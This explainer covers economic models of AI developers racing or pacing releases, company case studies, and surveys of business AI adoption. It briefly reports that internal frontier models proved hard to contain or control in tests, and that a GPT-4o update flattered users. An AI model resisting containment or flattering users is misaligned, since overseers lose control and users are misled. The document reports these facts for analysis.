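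| Gain from a head start | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| More than −E | Both release now |
| Between −E/2 and −E | Both release now or both wait, depending on what each expects |
| Less than −E/2 | Both wait |

Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both developers release now even though they would earn more in total if both waited. They attribute the race in the middle row to fear of missing out, because each developer releases early only if it expects the other to.

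Here is an example with invented numbers. A safe model earns $100 million per period for a developer with no competition, and a disaster costs the developer $1 billion. Each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the correlation is 0.5. Releasing now loses an average of $10 million in the first period. If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, a developer can expect these profits over both periods, in millions of dollars:

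| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 42.3 | 45.8 |
| Developer waits | 38.7 | 47.3 |

Both developers do best if they both wait. But a developer that expects its rival to release now earns $3.6 million more by releasing now too, so a rumour about the rival's plans could start a race. A fairly small first-mover advantage can also change the outcome, since both release now if the first mover's share is above 61.7%, whatever they expect the other to do, and both wait if it is below 55.8%.

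A higher correlation between the safety of the two models makes a race more likely, because a head start matters only if the rival also has a safe model to sell. In this example, where each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 only increases the chance that both are safe from 81% to 90%. If each model had a 50% chance of being unsafe, the same change would double the chance that both are safe, from 25% to 50%.

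Making developers pay for the harm does not necessarily prevent a race. Choi and colleagues show that a single developer chooses the socially best release date if

L = D ÷ (1 + C),

where D is the total harm from a disaster and C is the benefit to consumers of a safe model, both measured relative to the developer's profit. If consumers gain four times as much as the developer and a disaster does $5 billion of harm, the right liability is $1 billion, as in the example. Society would then want both developers to wait, but they may still race. Liability also has to be money that the developer can pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, releasing now earns an average of $40 million in the first period, and it would do so even without a rival.

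### When competition delays a release

Competition can also make developers wait too long, from the point of view of their joint profit. Suppose tests detect only 80% of unsafe models, and the two models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Each developer can then learn whether its own model is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases. With a 12.5% chance that the models are unsafe, and the other numbers as before, the expected profits in millions of dollars are:

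| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Developer waits | 35.0 | 21.3 |

Each developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn $21.3 million each. They would earn $25 million each if both released now. An early release is risky, but it shows before the second period whether the system is safe. If both rely on tests, there is a 36% chance that at least one test misses a fault.

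A rival's early release can therefore speed up or delay a developer's own release, depending on whether the developer's tests or the rival's experience is more informative. If the developer's tests are more informative, it has nothing to gain from watching the rival, and the rival's release makes it more eager to release too. If the rival's experience is more informative, the developer may prefer to let the rival take the risk. It may also wait in the hope that the rival's model fails and leaves it the whole market, even if the two models' risks are uncorrelated.

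Delaying a release may help everyone else even when it hurts the developers. Society is better off when both developers wait if a disaster would do enough harm and the two periods count equally.

### Three regimes

Choi and colleagues then allow any correlation and any quality of testing, but fix liability at one period's profit for a developer with no competition. Waiting can then raise joint profit only if λ is above 50%. They find three regimes:

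| Chance that a model is unsafe | First mover's share | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 67% | Above λ ÷ (2 − 2λ) | Race to the bottom |
| 50% to 73% | Below λ ÷ (2 − 2λ) | Too few early releases |
| Above 73% | Any | None, because nobody releases early |

At a 60% risk, for example, the dividing line is a share of 75%. Each distortion occurs only for some combinations of correlation and testing quality. The table also assumes developers choose the more profitable outcome when two are possible. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a race in the second regime too.

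These percentages are high because the assumed liability is so low, and they are not estimates of how dangerous a real model has to be to justify waiting. With liability at ten times one period's profit, waiting can become worthwhile at a risk of 9%.

In this model, developers are less likely to race when the danger is greater, because they know how large the risk is and expect to pay for part of the harm. In practice, a developer that underestimates the risk may release early even without a rival. Choi and colleagues also leave out developers' spending on safety, which competition could reduce even if it didn't change the release date.

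### Why secrecy makes slowing down harder

Developers could avoid a race by slowing down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace development of their most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

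Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without a government forcing them. They assume each firm chooses how fast to improve its model, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the better of the two models is ahead of safety research, there is a risk h per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

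A year's progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's at rate b. If the firms pace themselves, both advance at speed g and avoid the risk. In the simplest version, with h constant, the results are:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or pace.
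- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down, but a firm that does so while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead. If both slow down, neither falls behind, so each gives up less than it would by slowing down alone.

So far the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model stays internal for a fixed time before its release, and that rivals learn of it only then. A firm that has agreed to pace can secretly develop at full speed during this lag. By the time its rival notices, it has a lead of

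lag × (1 − g),

which the rival cannot close even at full speed. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a is 0.3, b is 0.2, safety research advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 20% a year. These numbers are invented. The model then gives the longest lag at which the firms can still keep to a common pace:

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest lag |
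|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Extending the lag from six months to a year would break the agreement if the risk were 6%, but would make no difference if it were 10%. The firms in the model agree about the risk and consider only their own lost profits. Real executives disagree about the risk, and one who puts it at 3% has little reason to slow down. But executives who also care about harm to other people would find pacing easier.

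Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track progress inside each company. If the evaluator shared its results with rivals promptly, companies would learn of each other's progress sooner, without anyone releasing a model.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Neither model shows how often real competition changes a release date. Nobody can observe the same company with and without a rival, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearest.

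Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, told staff that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported in an article quoted by Slashdot. Chief executive Sundar Pichai later said Google had held back because of safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). The two explanations overlap, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice also damages its maker's reputation.

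Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release (Fortune (2023)). A Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and accepted more risk. Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

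Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led its work on AI governance, told a meeting that month that products might not need 99% on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, and that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety.

Staff who tested Bard before its release found that it gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March members of Gennai's team judged the chatbot too harmful to release yet. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled them. Gennai said she added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

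The technology existed before ChatGPT, and Google relaxed its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's success, which is strong evidence that a rival changed Google's decision. But fear of losing market share may not have been Google's only reason. ChatGPT had also shown that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google could learn from that. In Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's success gives a firm both a competitor and better information, and either can lead to a release soon afterwards.

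Some current and former employees saw benefits in the change. Before the code red, Google's own engineers sometimes struggled to get access to its best models and tested ideas on other companies' models instead. Bureaucracy therefore caused part of the earlier delay, and competition can reduce it without making a product less safe.

Microsoft's case is less clear. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes a New York Times article reporting that reviewers at Microsoft raised similar concerns ten months before Google's did. Those concerns, raised around May 2022, were about technology for a chatbot that Microsoft was already planning. ChatGPT's success six months later cannot have caused that plan, though Microsoft may already have hoped to take search traffic from Google.

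### OpenAI's two alarms

By 2025 OpenAI had a lead to protect. In August it replaced GPT-4o, whose April update had flattered users, with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Some users found the new model cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

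The same month, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. The timing suggests that competition influenced the product's design, but OpenAI also had to please dissatisfied customers and investors. A company without rivals would still want people to use its chatbot more, but it would have less reason to fear losing them.

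The second alarm followed Google's release of Gemini 3 in November. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)). Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, according to Fortune (2025). Visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen from 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, but were still more than four times Gemini's.

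OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that the company had planned the release for later in the month but brought it forward to compete with Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the company's "code red" was the reason for the date. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), Simo says the company had worked on the model for many months, and other executives say outside customers had tested it for several weeks.

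Both accounts can be partly true. If customers had tested the model for weeks, OpenAI must have finished it before the code red, so it did not build the model in response to Gemini 3. Competition could still have made the release a week or two earlier. Whether that did any harm depends on what OpenAI would have done with the extra time, which neither account covers.

As part of the code red, Altman also told staff to postpone work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). These delays happened because OpenAI had limited engineers and chips, so speeding up one product meant slowing down others, not because it was waiting to see whether a rival's product was safe. Counting only ChatGPT's releases would therefore overstate how much competition sped up the company as a whole.

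### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have also written provisions about competition into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar provision in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and promised to press the American government to regulate if it used that provision.

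The argument for such a clause is that a careful developer prevents little harm by holding back once a careless one has released an equally dangerous model. The argument against it is that the careful developer's model may add to the harm, for example by reaching more people or having different faults. The developer also judges for itself whether the extra risk is small, and does so while it is losing customers.

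OpenAI's version of the clause limits how far standards can fall. If two developers both followed it, neither could weaken its safeguards first, and they could not both meet the requirement to keep their safeguards stronger than the other's. A race would have to start with a developer that has no such rule. The clause might also discourage a rival from releasing a model carelessly, since the rival would know that OpenAI could respond. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a common pace because each expects the other to race if it cheats.

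A clause that lets a company remove safeguards in response to rivals shows that the company has planned for competitive pressure, but not that it has given in to it. A public announcement that the company had used the clause, listing the safeguards it removed, would be better evidence.

### Models that developers limit or hold back

Developers sometimes limit a model's capabilities despite competition. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot accepted the lower score even though its rivals could advertise a higher one.

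The sacrifice was limited, since the previous model had scored 33% and the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement over it. Few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and a serious incident could have brought Moonshot trouble with regulators. The case shows that a developer can remove a dangerous skill when it loses little business by doing so, but it doesn't show what the developer would do if the same change made the model worse at ordinary programming.

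Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone could download and run it. Choi and colleagues assume that developers can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. Nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, so testing before release matters more. They recommend public support for open models because such models reduce the first mover's advantage. This support could make a race less likely, but it could also make each mistake harder to undo.

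The strongest evidence that AI developers are not simply racing to release models is that they have left some unreleased. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

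These two companies are among each other's closest rivals but haven't released those models, which suggests that competition doesn't always force an early release. However, employees' fears don't establish why a company is holding a model back. A developer may also keep a model internal because it is expensive to run, or because it is more useful for building the next model than for earning subscriptions. An announcement that a finished model had failed a safety requirement, along with the model's original release date, would be much clearer evidence that safety concerns delayed a release.

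Holding a model back can also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep, because rivals go longer without seeing how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag. During it, a company can use the withheld model for its own research and keep racing without releasing anything. In their analysis, firms face no danger from an AI model until its release, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

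## How fast firms have adopted AI, and what slows them

Other firms can start using a model only once its developer releases it, and most start much later. Economists were studying this kind of delay long before AI, and one of the best early studies was about maize.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which yields more than ordinary seed. Iowa's farmers increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from about a tenth to nine-tenths in roughly four years. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later and switched more slowly.

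Griliches found two causes. Seed companies had to breed hybrids for each region's soil and climate, and they began where they could sell the most. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it earned them more. If a hybrid raises yields by 15%, a farm growing 40 bushels an acre gains 6 bushels an acre, and a farm growing 20 gains 3. For the same reason, a small percentage improvement is worth more to a large firm than to a small one.

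Edwin Mansfield, in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), studied how 12 innovations spread in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The fastest reached half the large firms in its industry within about a year, while the slowest took 15 years. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable than their other investments and cost a smaller share of their assets. All 12 innovations eventually succeeded, so the study can't show how firms treat a new technology that may turn out to be useless.

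Both economists described adoption with an S-shaped curve:

share of firms using the technology = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m))).

Here t is time in years, K is the share of firms that will ever adopt, m is the date when half of those firms have adopted, and b sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 4.4 ÷ b years to go from 10% to 90% of K. Suppose two innovations each start with 5% of firms and will eventually reach all of them, and b is twice as large for the more profitable one.

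| Years later | Less profitable (b = 0.4) | More profitable (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 21% | 56% |
| 6 | 37% | 86% |
| 8 | 56% | 97% |

The more profitable innovation reaches every level of adoption in half the time. But after four years, someone looking only at the less profitable one might conclude that firms weren't interested in it.

Mansfield attributed the S-shaped adoption curve to imitation. In his account, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, and slows again when few firms are left to persuade. But the same curve can appear without any copying. If a technology gets steadily cheaper and most firms would gain a middling amount from it, the few that would gain the most adopt early, most firms adopt around the same time, and the few that would gain the least adopt last.

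### Why surveys give such different answers

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the results with two other surveys and estimates that about 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Census answers in more detail. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms use AI.

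| What the figure measures | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| Share of US employment at such firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Share of US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Share of US employment at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
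| Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Question wording accounts for some of the spread. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes had risen from 3.7% to about 10% in two years, then jumped to about 18% with the new question. The jump was 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. A factory that uses a chatbot in its sales office but not on its production line could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

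The measured rate of AI adoption depends on how firms are weighted, because large firms use AI more and employ most of the workforce. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7% of these large firms were using AI in October 2026, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. With these figures, the adoption rate is about 23% if every firm counts equally and about 34% if firms are weighted by their number of employees.

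Allen thinks differences in weighting and in who was sampled probably explain most of the gap between the Census figure and the American executives' 78%. Later work by Bonney and colleagues makes a large role for weighting less plausible, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

The rest of the gap must come mostly from who answers the surveys and what they are asked. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and the creation of visual content, and a list reminds people of technologies they might not have thought of as AI. Only 54% of American employment was at firms that used language models, so a good part of the 78% comes from firms that use only the other technologies. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their companies are keeping up. About a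 tenth of respondents to the Census survey did not know whether their business used AI, but even if all of those businesses did, the 18% would rise only to about 28%.

Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses reply to the Census Bureau's survey. The bureau still received 117,000 responses over the winter, so chance error is small. But if firms that use AI were one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms, a measured adoption rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 13%.

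Workers report AI use that their firms do not. In the Census survey, firms where workers use AI for their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the survey of workers, 41% use generative AI on the job. Both figures can be exactly right only if everyone at those firms uses AI and no one elsewhere does. The mismatch may arise partly because the Census survey excludes government offices and self-employed people, but some managers probably also don't know that their staff use AI, or don't think it worth mentioning.

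British figures vary as much. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The British Chambers of Commerce put the share at 54% (IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026)), and Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives put it at 71%. All of these surveys show rapid growth, so the rise in adoption is much better established than its current level.

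### Adoption sped up in 2026

Surveys that repeatedly ask similar firms the same question are the most useful for measuring the pace of adoption. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and firms with fewer than 20 employees showed no significant change. Between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later.

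Growth then picked up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that republishes the Census results, gives these figures for all American businesses with employees:

| Two weeks ending | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 (new wording) | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 25.0% |

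The share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks and by 5.1 in the next 22. By November it was above what firms had expected in the spring. An executive order made the Census Bureau change its wording to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", but this does not seem to have changed the answers much.

Assuming every firm eventually adopts AI, the figures for November 2025 and October 2026 fit an S-curve with b of about 0.5. Half of American firms would use AI by around the end of 2028, and 90% by 2033. At the pace of summer 2026 alone, b is about 0.7, and half of firms would use AI by spring 2028. The 90% estimate is much less certain, because an S-curve looks similar in its early years whether it will level off at 60% of firms or at all of them.

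Payment records suggest faster adoption among some firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Those records appear to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers probably aren't typical of American businesses.

### Many users, little effect so far

Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. In America, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Britain's statistics office found that, among firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI had risen from 12% to 35% since 2023, but the average adopter had only 1.6 AI tools (The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026)). Although 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, only 12% had used it every day of the previous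 week.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. When asked about the past three years, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. Averaging all the answers, the researchers estimate that AI raised productivity by 0.29% and left employment almost unchanged.

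An executive who reports no effect from AI may be unable to see one. If every employee uses AI for 1.5 hours a week and saves half an hour, the saving is 1.25% of a 40-hour week, and the firm gains only if employees do something useful with that time. Sales per employee can move by several per cent in a year because of prices or the weather, and very few firms keep some offices without AI as a comparison.

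The American job figures are consistent with the executives' answers. In the Census survey from the winter of 2025 to 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The ONS, the British statistics office, also finds no widespread change in headcount. These surveys would miss jobs lost at a company that failed because a rival used AI better, since they only cover businesses that are still operating.

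Companies also spend little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance chiefs, mostly at American companies, near the end of 2025. The median company with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger company planned to spend $300,000. Per employee, the medians were $357 at smaller companies and $258 at larger ones, or less than $30 a month. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of the spending at smaller companies and 54% at larger ones.

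A business that subscribes to a chatbot for $30 a month per employee pays almost no fixed cost. It can cancel the next month, so it loses little by not waiting for something better. By Mansfield's reasoning, such a small outlay should make adoption fast, and it may explain why firms with one to four employees now use AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen. But a firm that buys these subscriptions has probably not redesigned its employees' jobs.

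Executives expect more from the next few years, though their forecasts depend heavily on how researchers ask. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.25% over three years. At almost the same time, the finance chiefs' answers about revenue and employment implied a rise of 1.8% in 2026 alone. That is more than twice the annual rate in the first forecast, although the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both surveys.

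### The productivity J-curve

A valuable technology can also lower measured productivity at first. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because on a graph productivity dips before it rises. A firm that adopts a major technology has to train people, rewrite procedures and try things that fail. This work is an investment, but it produces nothing to sell yet, so it looks like wasted labour in the accounts.

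In an invented example, a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work in the first two years to redesign how the firm operates.

| Year | Employees working on the redesign | Gain in output for the others | Change in sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | −5.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 2% | −3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 6% | +3.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 10% | +10.0% |

The firm is worse off in total until the fourth year, even though the project is a good one. If most firms in a country were in their first or second year, the technology would appear to reduce productivity in national statistics. Later, the statistics would overstate the technology's benefit, because firms would be gaining from redesigns that nobody had recorded as investments.

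Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), describes factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Most did so in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

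Baslandze and colleagues see a similar lag in AI. The finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The gain they perceived for 2025 was close to the gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026, as if benefits reached revenue about a year late. But optimism about AI could also explain the match, since it would raise both a finance chief's estimate for 2025 and their forecasts for 2026.

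The survey evidence does not fit the J-curve very well. The curve begins with a costly reorganization and a dip, but the finance chiefs' figures implied a small gain of 0.6% in 2025, and their firms were mostly buying subscriptions rather than reorganizing. A simpler explanation for the typical firm is that AI has had little effect because people use it for only an hour or two a week. The J-curve may still fit the minority of firms that have spent heavily. If it does, the earliest of them should already be reporting larger gains than firms that started later, which researchers could check by surveying the same companies each year.

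### Where the time goes

A new AI capability takes time to come into wide use because a firm has to notice that AI can do a job, test it, connect it to existing software and data, reorganize the work around it and, in some industries, get legal approval. The following times are invented to illustrate how much the total delay can vary.

| Step | New ranking model at an online shop | AI for loan decisions at a bank |
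|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 week | 3 months |
| Testing | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| Integration | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| Reorganization | None | 6 months |
| Legal approval | None | 6 months |
| Total | 6 weeks | 3 years |

The shop employs engineers to look for better models, so it notices them quickly. A bank's lending managers have other work to do and, like the Italian firms that underestimated their competitors, may not know what other banks are using.

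Testing takes the bank longer because a borrower may take a year to miss a payment, while a shopper buys or leaves within minutes. The bank can try the system on past applications, but if the system would have approved someone the bank turned down, it can't tell whether that person would have repaid.

The shop's new model needs little integration because it reads the same data and runs on the same servers as the old one, but the bank's records may sit in several systems that weren't designed to work together. UK government research on 20 technologies, including AI, found that a quarter of businesses spent more than 10% of annual turnover on buying and integrating a technology. Few companies would spend that much after seeing only a demonstration, and 40% of businesses said proof that a technology works helped them adopt it.

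The shop can change its ranking model without changing anyone's job, but loan officers at the bank who used to judge applications would now check the system's judgements, which takes different skills and perhaps fewer people. Skills also matter in studies of many firms. Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, find that European firms need basic data skills to adopt AI at all, and that having machine learning specialists makes adoption even more likely. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues) finds that adoption in Denmark depends more on a firm's size, digital infrastructure and educated staff than on how well it is performing. This is compatible with Griliches and Mansfield, who were interested in the profit from the innovation itself. A firm with skilled staff can expect to profit more from the same AI system, whatever its profits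 are today.

The last step varies by country and by use. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, so they can't use a system whose decisions they can't explain. Hospitals face similar obstacles with diagnostic tools.

Even so, in surveys, businesses in regulated industries are at least as likely as the average business to use AI. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In May, the figure for finance and insurance was 33.9%, against a national average of 19.8%. A clinic can write marketing emails with AI without a regulator's approval, and the Census Bureau counts it the same way as a clinic that uses AI to read scans. Law delays particular uses much more than it delays whole industries, so a high adoption rate in health care is weak evidence of how soon AI will be making diagnoses.

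The steps may also overlap, or a firm may have to start over. If a bank discovers during legal review that it can't explain its system's decisions, it has to choose another system and test again.

### Will diffusion stay slow?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument that firms will adopt AI slowly. They argue that organizations are slow to change, and that adoption has to go even more slowly in risky work, where firms must learn from real use which mistakes a system makes. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

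They also cite an August 2024 survey, which found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More than a year later, the executives' 1.5 hours a week is just under 4% of a 40-hour week, so the slow view has held up well on depth of use.

It has held up less well on the number of firms. The share of American firms using AI grew by more than 40% in the 11 months to October 2026, and faster towards the end. AI developers' revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same two years, the share of firms answering yes to the old Census question less than tripled. Part of the difference comes from people who pay for ChatGPT at home, and from higher prices paid by a few heavy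 users. But existing business customers must also be using AI more, which a yes-or-no survey can't detect. Daily requests to AI tools at the cross-border shopping platform rose about twentyfold in one year, but such a survey would have counted the platform as one adopter throughout.

Heavy use of AI may stay concentrated in a few activities, such as software engineering, which Allen suggests could use enough AI to justify much of the investment in it. AI revenue could then keep growing while most firms still used AI for an hour or two a week.

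The more serious objection to the view that adoption will be slow is that AI agents can now do some of the work that slows it. The kind of agent that rewrote GitHub's Copilot software could also connect a bank's old systems or convert its records. Earlier technologies did not do this kind of work. An electric motor, for example, could not rearrange the factory floor.

In the invented bank, an agent that cut integration from nine months to one would shorten the total delay from 36 months to 28, or by 22%. If it also halved the reorganization time by writing new procedures and training material, the delay would be 25 months. The bank would still have to wait for borrowers to repay and for lawyers to finish. It can't check a loan with automated tests, as GitHub did with its new code. So agents should help most in work whose results are quick to check, where adoption is already fastest, and the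 gap between the online shop and the bank could grow.

New companies can skip some of these steps because they have no old software to connect and no existing jobs to reorganize. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms in Britain were more likely to use AI. AI could therefore spread partly as customers move from older firms to new ones built around it.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models AI adoption as a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms can afford it and begin to win back some of that share. In the model, this shift starts when about 15% of firms have adopted AI, a level the United States has already passed. The model does not include licensing requirements, such as the licence a new bank needs before it can lend.
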